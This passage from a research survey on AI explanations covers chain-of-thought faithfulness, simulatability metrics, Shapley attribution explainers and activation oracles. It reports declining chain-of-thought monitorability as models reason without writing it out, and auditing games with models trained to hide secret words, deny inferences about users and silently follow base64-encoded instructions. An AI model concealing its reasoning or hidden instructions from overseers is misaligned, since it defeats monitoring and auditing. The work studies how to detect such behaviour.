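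Small edits are harder to design. Some researchers insert random words, which may produce sentences unlike the model's usual input. Others change one concept at a time, which misses decisions that depend on a combination of facts. When Mayne and colleagues applied one such method to medical records of breast cancer patients, it produced records with contradictory details. They also mention a case in which a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea, and the edited question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. Even if the explanation is faithful, an observer can't work out the model's next answer without knowing what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

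A rationale that listed everything in the input would also pass every time, because it would always mention the changed word, but it wouldn't show the reader which parts mattered.

Researchers working with images tried to get around this problem by comparing which inputs affected the answer with which affected the explanation. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022) proposed three such measures. Attribution-Similarity scores how much each part of the question and image contributes to the answer and to the explanation, then measures how similar the two sets of scores are. The other two measures adapt an older pair of tests for highlighted text. NLE-Sufficiency tests whether the inputs behind the explanation are enough to support the answer on their own, and NLE-Comprehensiveness measures how much worse the answer gets without them.

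Ambsdorf tried the measures on e-UG, the two-network system from 2021. Its explanation network receives the question and the predicted answer as well as the features computed by the answering network, so it can generate a reasonable explanation from the question and answer alone. Removing these extra inputs should force it to rely on the features and make its explanations more faithful. Attribution-Similarity rose for the text on e-SNLI-VE, but it did not rise as expected for the images, or for either kind of input on VQA-X. The other two measures did not necessarily agree with it. It is hard to tell from these results alone whether the measures failed or the changes to e-UG did not make it more faithful.

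Even similar scores would not show that the written reasons produced the answer. If a model answers "yellow" and mentions a yellow peel only because of the word "banana", Attribution-Similarity would be high, but the explanation would wrongly imply that the model used the photograph.

In later tests, Pitta and colleagues and Asadi and colleagues blacked out the images or left them out. This doesn't require attribution scores, but it can only catch explanations that ignore the image completely. For chains of thought in text, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) proposes a framework for testing whether the faithfulness measures are reliable.

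### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps someone predict the target model's outputs. The obvious measure compares how well an observer guesses the model's answer with and without the explanation, but it would give a perfect score to an explanation that only states the answer, such as "the answer is B".

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduces a correction for explanations that give away the answer. Its observer is a small language model, T5-Base, trained to predict another model's answers. The observer predicts each answer three times, from the question and explanation together, from the question alone and from the explanation alone. If the prediction from the explanation alone is right, the explanation "leaks" the answer.

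Let ŷ be the model's answer, x the question and ê the explanation. The symbol 1[ŷ | x, ê] equals 1 if the observer guesses ŷ correctly from x and ê, and 0 otherwise. The researchers divide the explanations into n₁ that leak and n₀ that don't, then calculate the average improvement in each group:

LAS₁ = (1/n₁) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]), summed over leaking explanations

LAS₀ = (1/n₀) Σ (1[ŷ | x, ê] − 1[ŷ | x]), summed over non-leaking explanations

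LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁).

In an invented example, two models each explain ten answers. Model A usually just repeats its answer, and its other explanations are vague. Model B gives informative reasons.

| Explanations | Number | Guessed correctly from the question alone | Guessed correctly with the explanation | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, leaking | 8 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Model A, non-leaking | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
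| Model B, leaking | 5 | 3 | 5 | 0.4 |
| Model B, non-leaking | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |

For both models, the observer goes from five correct guesses to nine, an uncorrected improvement of 0.4. The adjusted scores are ½(0 + 0.5) = 0.25 for Model A and ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4 for Model B.

The difference comes from the non-leaking group, where an explanation can help only by adding something to the question. For example, if the question is whether a coin or a piano fits in a pocket, the explanation "It is much smaller than the other one" doesn't reveal the answer by itself, but someone who has read the question can use it to choose the coin.

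A good reason often makes the answer obvious, so leaking is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations leak about 85% of the time in CoS-E, the commonsense dataset, and about 97% in e-SNLI, the sentence-pair dataset. Such high rates are a problem for their measure. If 97% of 1,000 explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 30. The correction is also incomplete, because Model A still scores 0.25 mostly by repeating itself.

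Hase and colleagues compared systems that write a reason for a given answer with systems that write a reason before choosing an answer. They scored the explanations on whether they help with prediction. The first kind of system scored higher, and the best system came close to the score for human explanations, though this is a modest standard on CoS-E because many of its human explanations are poor. The higher score does not mean that a reason written after the answer is more likely to have caused it.

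### Predicting what the model does next

Mayne and colleagues removed most of the leakage problem by changing the task. Their observers already know the model's answer to one question and have to predict its answer to a similar one, so an explanation that only repeats the first answer gives them no new information.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on binary decisions from seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whom a self-driving car should hit. They used 7,000 pairs of cases. The second case in each pair was usually another real record that differed from the first in at most two features, such as the patient's age and blood pressure. This avoids the implausible patients that artificial edits can create. Five language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation.

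The score, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations deliver:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raise accuracy from 70% to 80%, for instance, NSG is 0.10/0.30, or 33%.

Explanations improved observers' predictions for all 18 models, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Results were similar when observers read chains of thought instead of explanations addressed to a user. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) also compared predictions before and after an explanation, using edited questions from a single domain, and reported positive results.

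The result could instead arise because any sensible argument for an answer might help an observer, whether or not it describes how the model decided. To check this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. If a model has privileged access, meaning an advantage in explaining itself, its own explanation should help the observer more.

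In all five families, a model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations, but not by much. NSG for the GPT-5 family was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models'. For Gemma 3 it was 35.0% and 33.2%. Explanations from other models, which had seen only the question and the answer, gave between 88% and 95% of the benefit, depending on the family. The remainder is evidence of self-knowledge, and it appeared even in Gemma 3, which had no separate chain of thought to consult. Different models may decide in similar ways, in which case another model's explanation could be accurate by coincidence.

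Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen 3 model and in roughly 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. In one driving dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between carrying on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It carried on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

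Most of the misleading explanations did not fit the pattern of that case, which looks like a hidden bias. On the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the two people differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age. Explanations helped least on the moral dilemmas, where the average NSG was 6.0%, and most on diabetes, where it was 42.8%.

Inconsistent answers account for part of the shortfall, because answers that vary at random can't be reliably predicted. An observer who knew each model's most likely answer to every question would still reach an NSG of only 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' actual scores were about 35%, so randomness is not the main cause.

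The conditions are otherwise favourable, because the cases have only a handful of labelled features, there are two possible answers, and the tasks create no obvious incentive for concealment. The study provides the best evidence here that self-explanations contain useful information, but an average gain on such tasks would not justify relying on a particular explanation of a medical or legal decision.

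### Reasoning that never reaches the page

A chain of thought is easiest to trust when the model could not have solved the problem without writing it. If a calculation is too long for the model to do internally, it has to write the working in the text, even if the text also contains mistakes or omissions.

This safeguard is getting weaker. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests leading models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let others catch a model's misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than the team had expected.

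One of these properties is the need to write out hard reasoning. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models in the tests had reached only about 6 minutes. A separate forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes across a wider set of tasks. The same team had previously used data up to April 2026 to forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028.

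The written reasons may still be true, but a reader can no longer assume that a difficult answer must have come from them. The model may have worked the answer out internally and then written a derivation that could differ from how it got there. I also expect the three-dots test to find fewer chains of thought that matter, because the model can answer without them.

 Rationales that follow the answer never had this safeguard.

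The trend will probably continue, because it seems to be a by-product of improving models. In the OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models which predict text more accurately after pretraining also reason better without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs, can make the model better at controlling what its chain of thought contains. The researchers describe both abilities as imperfect indicators, but they expect chains of thought to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

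## Can one pretrained model score which inputs mattered to other models?

One pretrained model can score which inputs mattered to other models, but so far only within narrow limits. One pretrained explainer works for many image classifiers if they share an image encoder. Another estimates scores for small tables without running the target model, but its estimates are often poor, and no explainer of this kind could work for some pairs of models.

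Both produce attributions, which are sets of scores for how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Attributions do not depend on what the target model writes about itself, so they avoid the main weakness of chains of thought, though they have other weaknesses.

### Shapley values

The most common kind of attribution is the Shapley value. In game theory, it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. Here the players are the input features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output.

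Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the features in the set S are known. For a model with m features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φ_j = Σ [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain j. The second bracket is the amount that j adds to S. The first is a weight, which makes the total equal to the average amount that j adds over all the orders in which someone could reveal the features.

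Suppose a bank's model uses income and savings to predict whether an applicant will repay a loan. Its average prediction is 40%. For one applicant, income alone raises the prediction to 60%, savings alone raise it to 50%, and the two together raise it to 90%. Income therefore adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, while savings add 10 or 30:

φ_income = ½(60 − 40) + ½(90 − 50) = 30

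φ_savings = ½(50 − 40) + ½(90 − 60) = 20.

The two scores add up to 50 points, the gap between this applicant's prediction and the average. Shapley values always add up in this way.

The example needed v for four sets of features: neither, income, savings and both. With m features there are 2^m sets, so ten features have 1,024 and a picture cut into 196 patches has about 10^59. Computing a single v(S) can also take many runs of the model, because most models cannot run with a feature missing. Each run fills in the missing features with different values, and v(S) is the average of the outputs.

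In practice, people estimate Shapley values from a sample of feature sets. Kernel SHAP, a popular method, hides random sets of features, records the model's output each time and fits a linear model to the results. The estimates can be very noisy. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025) ran Kernel SHAP twice on the same image classifiers, each time using 500 random sets of the 49 patches in each image. The two runs' lists of the ten most important patches typically had only three or four in common, while two random lists would share about two.

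### Learning to predict the scores

Amortisation moves most of this work into training. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a two-stage version for text classifiers. The first stage calculates reference scores φ for a set of training texts, using the most stable estimator available. The second trains a network based on BERT, a small pretrained language model, to predict a score φ̂ for each token by minimising the average of (φ̂ − φ)². The network can then score every token in a new text in one pass, without running the classifier being explained.

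The network predicts what the slow calculation would have given, based on the texts it trained on. It is most likely to be wrong about unusual inputs, where the target model may behave unexpectedly and people have the most reason to want an explanation.

An ordinary amortised explainer also works for only one target model. Each new target needs new reference scores and new training, which is worthwhile only if someone wants enough explanations to justify the extra computation. In *TVE*, Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2023) tried to remove this restriction for images.

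### One explainer for many image classifiers

Many image classifiers have two parts. An encoder, pretrained on a large collection of pictures, turns an image into a list of numbers (768 for ViT-Base). A small classifier head turns that list into class probabilities for one task. Developers often reuse an encoder and train only a new head. The Transferable Vision Explainer (TVE, also circulated as LETA) takes advantage of this reuse by learning about the encoder once and adding the head later.

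Wang and colleagues cut each picture into 14 × 14 patches. For each patch z, they run the encoder on two altered pictures. One keeps z and its neighbours and sets all other pixels to zero, which is roughly their average value, and the encoder turns it into the list g_z. The other removes z and its neighbours and keeps the rest, which gives h_z. The explainer receives the unaltered picture and learns to predict both lists for every patch by reducing the average of

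‖ĝ_z − g_z‖² + ‖ĥ_z − h_z‖².

No classification task appears in this objective. To explain why a target chose class y, the user passes the predicted lists through the target's own head H:

score of z = log H(ĝ_z; y) − log H(ĥ_z; y).

Suppose the patches around a dog's ear would give "dog" a probability of 60% on their own, and the rest of the picture would give it 30%. The patches' score is log(0.6/0.3), or about 0.69. If a piece of lawn would give "dog" 5% on its own and the rest of the picture would give it 90%, the lawn's score is about −2.9.

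The method evaluates each patch in only two settings, with everything else present and with everything else gone, so its scores are not Shapley values. On 100 images, these two-setting scores correlated positively with averages over 16 or 32 random settings.

The explainer carries over to new tasks but not to new encoders. Wang and colleagues trained a separate one for each of ViT-Base, Swin-Base and DeiT-Base, each for 200,000 steps on ImageNet. A user also needs the target model's head, so TVE cannot explain a model available only through a web service. If developers retrain the encoder along with the head, the explainer is based on an encoder that the target no longer uses. In tests of this case on two datasets, the explainer still performed nearly as well as a version trained further on the retrained encoder.

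Wang and colleagues compared TVE with ViT-Shapley, an amortised explainer, after training both on ImageNet. The table gives Fidelity+, the average fall in the predicted probability when they removed the patches that an explainer ranked highest. A higher Fidelity+ is better.

| Task and encoder | ViT-Shapley | TVE with a general ImageNet head | TVE with the target's own head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats or dogs, ViT-Base | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
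| Cats or dogs, Swin-Base | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Cats or dogs, DeiT-Base | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Imagenette, ViT-Base | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| Imagenette, Swin-Base | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Imagenette, DeiT-Base | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

TVE beat ViT-Shapley in every row, but ViT-Shapley normally trains on data from the task it explains, and here it had none. In the middle column, a general ImageNet head replaced the target's own, so the scores no longer reflected what the target had learned for its task, yet the results barely changed. The tasks are probably too close to ImageNet for the head to matter much, since Imagenette consists of ten ImageNet classes. A harder test would use a classifier for something other than the main object, such as rust on cars.

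Wang and colleagues also report that TVE beat most of the conventional methods they tried. But they let Kernel SHAP and LIME use only 25 altered versions of each picture to score its patches.

### Deletion and insertion tests

Fidelity+ is a form of deletion test. Researchers remove patches in order of importance, highest first, and track the probability of the predicted class. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly. An insertion test starts with a blank image and restores the patches in the same order, so a good ranking should make the probability rise quickly. These tests are popular because they run the target model itself and do not need a "correct" explanation.

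Tests that blank out patches can mislead because the target model doesn't normally receive images with blank squares. Its probability for a class may fall because the input is unfamiliar, even if the missing patches contained no evidence for that class. Results may also depend on whether researchers fill the gaps with grey, a blur or a plausible background. TVE has an advantage on Fidelity+ because it learned to predict the effects of setting patches to zero, which is also how Fidelity+ removes them.

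Redundant evidence causes another problem. A classifier might recognise a dog from either its ear or its tail, and an explanation might rank the ear first, the lawn second and the tail last. This ranking does perfectly on the insertion test because the ear alone is enough for "dog", but badly on the deletion test because the probability stays high until the tail is removed. A single ranking may not do well on both tests, because insertion measures whether the top patches are sufficient and deletion measures whether they are necessary.

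### Editing the target instead

Yoshikawa and colleagues do without a separate explainer and change the target's weights. They fine-tuned two copies of CLIP, the model that matches pictures to captions, on ImageNet. One copy learned only to classify, while the other also learned to score patches, with Kernel SHAP results as its reference. They call the difference between the two sets of weights an "explainability vector", and they added it to CLIP classifiers for other tasks:

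new weights = θ_target + 0.7 × (θ_explaining − θ_classifying).

The ten test datasets included satellite images, traffic signs and handwritten digits, which differ from ImageNet much more than TVE's tasks do. Average accuracy fell only slightly, from 89.0% before the edit to 88.6% after. The rank correlation between the model's patch scores and the Kernel SHAP scores rose from −0.15 to 0.20, on a scale from −1 to 1. Models trained on each dataset's own Kernel SHAP scores reached only 0.24.

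Noise in the reference scores partly explains why these numbers are low. The edited models matched the reference's ten most important patches better than a fresh Kernel SHAP run did, even one with 1,000 random sets per image. Training may average out some of the noise. In deletion and insertion tests, the edited models' scores beat random scores in all 40 comparisons and equalled or beat Kernel SHAP's in 36.

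In one control, the researchers shuffled the reference maps among the training pictures, so that a picture of a bird might be paired with the map for a lorry, and made a new vector. This vector still produced 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in picking the most important patch. Most of the agreement in ranking therefore seems to come from a general pattern, perhaps a preference for the middle of the picture, rather than from the content of each picture.

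This approach requires permission to edit the target model, which must be derived from the same CLIP checkpoint, and the resulting scores explain the edited model. TVE doesn't edit the target, but the model it explains may not be the one people want to deploy. When Yoshikawa and colleagues used the public version of TVE, it explained a simple classifier on top of TVE's own frozen encoder. That classifier was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the fine-tuned CLIP models.

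### Explaining a model without running it

*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) needs no access to the target model. It is meant for cases such as a loan applicant wanting to know why they were rejected when the lender keeps its model secret.

ExplainerPFN takes a table of inputs and the target model's prediction for each row. It builds on TabPFN, a foundation model for tables. TabPFN makes predictions for a new dataset by reading the whole dataset at once, without changing its weights. It learned to do this from more than 100 million artificial datasets, according to *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026).

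The training tables for ExplainerPFN are artificial too. A program draws a random network of causes and effects with 2 to 10 variables, generates data from it and chooses one variable as the outcome. It then trains a small neural network to predict that outcome and calculates the network's Shapley values. ExplainerPFN receives the table and the predictions, but not the neural network, and learns to predict the Shapley values. For each Shapley value, it assigns a probability p_k to each possible value b_k, and training reduces −log p for the correct one. The estimate is the weighted average, Σ b_k p_k. A last step adjusts the estimates so that they add up to the right total for each row.

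Fonseca and Stoyanovich tested ExplainerPFN on 11 real datasets with 4 to 10 features each. One set of target models were random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. They compared ExplainerPFN with explainers that had the true Shapley values for a few rows, including a version of TabPFN. The table gives correlations with the random forests' Shapley values for six datasets, followed by the average for all 11.

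| Dataset | Features | ExplainerPFN, no examples | TabPFN, 4 examples | TabPFN, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forged banknotes | 4 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| Hepatitis | 4 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Heart | 6 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Abalone | 7 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Echocardiogram | 8 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| Flags | 10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Average of all 11 | | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.55 |

On average, then, ExplainerPFN without examples did slightly better than TabPFN with four and worse than TabPFN with ten. This is impressive for a method that never runs the target, but an average correlation of 0.44 is not good enough for telling someone why they didn't get a loan. (The paper also states that explainers can achieve high fidelity with as few as two examples. Its own results contradict this, since no explainer with two examples exceeded 0.42 on any dataset.)

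Correlations can also hide errors in what people most want to know. For hepatitis, ExplainerPFN's correlation was 0.64, but it picked the most important of the four features for only 28% of patients, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a separate test on predictions of public health insurance coverage in Alabama, it agreed well with the standard method about education and income but less well about sex, which an auditor looking for discrimination would particularly want to check.

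ExplainerPFN's accuracy falls steeply as the number of features grows (rank correlation −0.83), and none of the tests on real data went beyond ten features. The artificial training tables also differ from real datasets, whose columns correlate with each other about twice as strongly on average and whose values are more skewed. More realistic training tables might therefore help, but they would not solve the problem described next.

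### Two models with the same outputs

Suppose a lender's table has two yes-or-no features: whether an applicant lives in a certain district and whether they belong to a minority group. Half of the applicants live in the district, and these are the same applicants who belong to the group. Model A uses only the district feature and outputs 1 ("high risk") for people who live there. Model B uses only the group feature and outputs 1 for members. The two models give the same output for every applicant in the table.

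Shapley values depend on how one fills in a missing feature. The interventional (or marginal) method draws the missing value from the whole table, regardless of the known features. The conditional method draws it only from rows that match the known features.

Take an applicant with both features. The average output is 0.5, and the output with both features known is 1. For Model A, knowing the district gives 1. Under the interventional method, knowing only the group gives 0.5, because the district could still be either. The scores for Model A are

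φ_district = ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 0.5) = 0.5

φ_group = ½(0.5 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.

For Model B they are reversed. Under the conditional method, knowing the group also gives 1, because everyone in the group lives in the district. Each feature then scores ½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − 1) = 0.25, whichever model the lender uses.

| | District | Minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
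| Model B, interventional | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either model, conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An explainer that receives only the table and the outputs has the same input in both cases, so it must return the same scores. It therefore cannot give correct interventional scores for both models, regardless of its size or how much it has trained. Conditional scores avoid this problem because they depend only on the outputs for inputs that occur, so the table and outputs determine them if there are enough rows.

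It is not entirely clear whether ExplainerPFN learns to predict conditional or interventional Shapley values. Fonseca and Stoyanovich define the Shapley value with the conditional formula, but they compute the training labels with SHAP, a standard set of methods for calculating Shapley values. When describing the labels, they do not specify how SHAP fills in missing features. They note elsewhere that Kernel SHAP is interventional by default, so the labels may well be interventional too.

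If so, training contains cases like Models A and B, where nearly identical inputs have different correct answers. ExplainerPFN can only learn how common each answer is. If the two kinds of model were equally common, it would give 0.5 and 0 equal probability and report their average, 0.25. That equals the conditional score in this example, but for either model it is wrong by 0.25 on both features. Reporting only the average also hides that there were two possible answers.

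Fonseca and Stoyanovich acknowledge that a table and its predictions do not determine a model's scores. They say that ExplainerPFN is meant to be "true to the data" rather than "true to the model", and is not meant to recover the scores of any specific model. But they evaluate it by comparing its output with the scores of specific models. If the labels are conditional, the two-model problem goes away, but the scores no longer show whether a model uses an input. An auditor who saw 0.25 for the minority group could wrongly conclude that Model A uses it.

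Exact duplicates are rare in real data, but strong correlations are common. The abalone dataset consists largely of size and weight measurements that rise and fall together, with an average correlation of 0.89. When the target was a neural network, ExplainerPFN scored only 0.11 on this dataset, while TabPFN scored 0.64 with ten examples, perhaps because the examples showed which measurements the target relied on. The pattern is not consistent, however. Ten examples helped little when the target was a random forest, and ExplainerPFN also failed on the flags dataset, where most features are only weakly correlated.

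Models pretrained on tables can produce Shapley scores, so pretraining on tables is not the cause of the difficulty. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) builds the scores into a tabular foundation model, so the network that makes a prediction also scores the inputs. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* explicitly targets the conditional scores. It gives TabPFN only the features in S, so that TabPFN's prediction estimates v(S) directly.

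An auditor who could query the lender's model would need only one query to tell A from B. For an imaginary applicant who lives in the district but does not belong to the group, Model A would output 1 and Model B would output 0. Fonseca and Stoyanovich recommend ExplainerPFN mainly as a triage tool for when nobody can query the model, and advise checking important findings against the model itself whenever possible.

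## Can a language model be trained to answer questions about another model's activations?

A language model can learn to answer questions about another model's activations. Some of these explainers have recovered secret words that researchers had trained the target model not to say. But they miss most of those words, and on some tasks a well-chosen prompt to the target model works as well or better.

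These activation explainers take activations as input and reply in ordinary sentences. Unlike ExplainerPFN, they need access to the target model's internals, but they can answer questions about things that attribution scores don't show, such as the target model's assumptions about its user.

### Inserting an activation into a prompt

A language model's last layers already turn activations into words. The logit lens, an early interpretability method, applies the model's output matrix directly to an activation from a middle layer. This gives a list of the tokens the model would rank highest if it stopped there. The method produces only single tokens, and it treats a middle-layer activation as if it had the same format as a final one.

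*Patchscopes* (2024) uses the model's full ability to generate text instead. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with the prompt "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?". A researcher runs the model on this prompt but replaces the activation at the question mark with one taken from a different text. Because the prompt repeats each item, the next token should name whatever the activation represents. Other prompts can elicit related facts. For example, a prompt for the largest city should produce "London" from an activation for "United Kingdom". SelfIE, which appeared at about the same time, works similarly.

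Neither method trains the model to process an activation transplanted from elsewhere, so its output can be distorted or incomplete. A very small amount of training seems to help. In *Self-Interpretable Concept Representations*, Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues keep the model frozen and learn only how to rescale and shift the inserted vector. This requires 4,097 trained numbers for a model with 4,096 numbers per activation. They report reliable descriptions across several tasks and model families.

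LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the explainer on examples that each contain activations, a question and an answer. A language model first writes an instruction for the target model, such as to evoke "triumphant hubris" in its next reply. The researchers run the target on this instruction and save its activations. The question might be how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer would mention self-assured victory. The explainer receives the activations and the question, but not the instruction, and learns to reproduce the answer, much as rationale models learn to reproduce human reasons. The training has a similar gap, because the answer describes the instruction and nobody checks whether the activations contain that information, so training rewards a good guess when they don't.

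### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues wanted an explainer that could handle questions very unlike those in its training data. They call it an activation oracle, and it works in four steps:

1. Run the target model on a text and save the activations from one layer, at one or more positions.
2. Write a prompt for the oracle that contains the layer number, one placeholder for each saved activation, and a question. With three activations from layer 18, the prompt could be "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?"
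3. Run the oracle on this prompt. After its second layer, add each saved activation to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder.
4. Let the oracle's remaining layers run as usual and generate an answer.

The third step needs care because activations from different layers can differ greatly in size. If h is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and v is the saved one, the new activation is

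h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. Dividing v by its length leaves only its direction, and multiplying by ‖h‖ makes it as long as h. If h has length 50 and v has length 400, for instance, the formula shrinks v to an eighth of its size before adding it. The oracle can therefore accept activations from any layer, or even the difference between two activations, without adjustment. It can't use anything that the length of v might have encoded, however.

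LatentQA replaces h instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacing h after the second layer, the activations' lengths grew 100,000-fold during training.

For the three open target models, the oracle is a copy of the target with a low-rank adapter. The researchers used a million training examples of three kinds. (A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot.)

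| Task | Examples | Typical question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-prompt questions, from LatentQA | 64,000 | What is the assistant's tone? | A language model that has read the system prompt |
| Yes/no classification | 336,000 | Is this statement true? | Labels in seven existing datasets |
| Predicting nearby tokens | 600,000 | Which tokens came before these activations, or after them? | The text itself |

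The third task needs no labelling, so researchers can make as many examples as they like from any collection of text. The oracle never has to predict the tokens that supplied the activations, so it has to use what the activations contain about the surrounding text.

In all three tasks, someone with the original text could work out the answer without seeing the activations. Training therefore never requires the oracle to find information that exists only in the target's weights.

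### Uncovering planted secrets

An auditing game is a test in which researchers fine-tune a model to have some knowledge or habit that it won't reveal when asked, and an auditor has to find out what it is. Because the researchers planted the secret, they know the correct answer.

Karvonen and colleagues used three secret-keeping games designed by Cywiński and colleagues. In Taboo, each of 20 copies of Google's Gemma-2-9B gives hints about a word such as "moon" but never says it. In the second game, the model answers as though the user has a particular gender but denies knowing the user's gender. In the third, Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction and follows it without acknowledging it. The instruction is written in base64, a code that makes text look like random characters.

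The oracles had been trained only on activations from the original models, not from the fine-tuned copies. For Taboo, the researchers asked a fine-tuned copy for the secret word, and it gave a harmless reply. They then passed the copy's activations to the oracle and asked, "What is the secret word in this text?"

The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. It recovered hidden instructions 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The earlier methods used hand-tuned procedures with up to four steps, while the oracle needed one question.

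Besides interpretability methods, the comparison included approaches that used no activations. The best of these had the model complete a message beginning "The secret is...". The oracle equalled or beat this approach on two of the games, but the approach was better at revealing hidden instructions.

With a success rate of 21%, the oracle missed about four words out of five, and its results depended on which activations it received. An oracle trained only on the system-prompt questions scored 4.4% on Taboo with activations from the full sequence, but 21.6% with a single activation from the start of the model's reply. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using the full sequence by default because it worked better on most other tests. An auditor who didn't know the secret couldn't easily tell that Taboo was an exception.

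The fourth game was about harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained six models, each on risky financial advice, dangerous extreme sports advice or bad medical advice, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary chat. They gave each fine-tuned model and its original the same harmless request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The oracle described the difference, and an agent based on GPT-5 used ten of these descriptions to work out what the fine-tuning had been about.

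The agent scored an average of 2 out of 5, the same as it did with Activation Difference Lens, a specialised method that requires tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the agent identified the topic, such as finance, but did not notice that the advice was dangerous. Karvonen and colleagues think higher scores may have been impossible, because only one of the six models gave a significant number of misaligned answers outside its topic. If so, the game could not have shown which method was better.

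### More data or more varied data?

Karvonen and colleagues compared oracles trained on one, two or all three tasks. The oracle trained on all three did best in 10 of 12 combinations of target model and test. Because each extra task also added training examples, they ran another experiment on Qwen3-8B to separate the effect of task variety from that of the number of examples.

| Training data | Total examples | System-prompt and yes/no examples | Nearby-token examples |
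|---|---|---|---|
| Two tasks | 400,000 | 400,000 | 0 |
| Three tasks, reduced | 400,000 | 160,000 | 240,000 |
| Three tasks, full | 1,000,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 |

The reduced three-task mixture beat the two-task mixture on most measures, although it had less than half as many examples with labelled answers. The full mixture did best overall. Its advantage over the reduced mixture is due to having more data, since the two have the same proportions.

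The evidence that task variety helps is less clear, because the experiment added only one new task. The result may show that predicting nearby tokens is especially useful, rather than that variety helps in general. The researchers also wrote 180,000 yes/no questions about features, or recurring patterns, in the target model's activations. Training on these and related examples produced modest gains on some classification tests, but little improvement on the auditing games and a few slightly worse results.

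### What an oracle can't tell you

Karvonen and colleagues report that their oracles often give wrong answers. The oracles were not trained to express uncertainty, so they answer even when they have little evidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) examines this problem. The oracles also don't explain mechanism. For example, an oracle might report that a model's activations represent the word "moon", but not which parts of the network produced that representation or whether it affects the reply.

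The test models were simple, too. Each had one planted behaviour, while the training of a commercial chatbot changes many behaviours at once.

On some practical tasks, reading activations may not be worth the effort. In an informal test, Qwen3-8B gave 14 details about the film *Her*, three of them false. The oracle flagged three statements as doubtful, and two of them were false. Asking Qwen3-8B follow-up questions about its claims worked about as well.

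A summary of the work published by Anthropic raises a more basic concern that an oracle may make inferences the target model has not made. Suppose the target model has picked up several clues about a user but has not put them together. The oracle could combine the clues itself and answer that the user is Irish. That answer might be right about the user but wrong about what the target model had concluded.

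A linear probe is less likely to make this mistake. It is a simple classifier that detects one property from a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation, so it can't do much reasoning of its own. But someone has to train a new probe for each property, while the researchers hope that oracles can serve as probes "on demand", where the user only types a question. Both methods only test for what someone thought to ask about.

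### Passing the activation through a list of concepts

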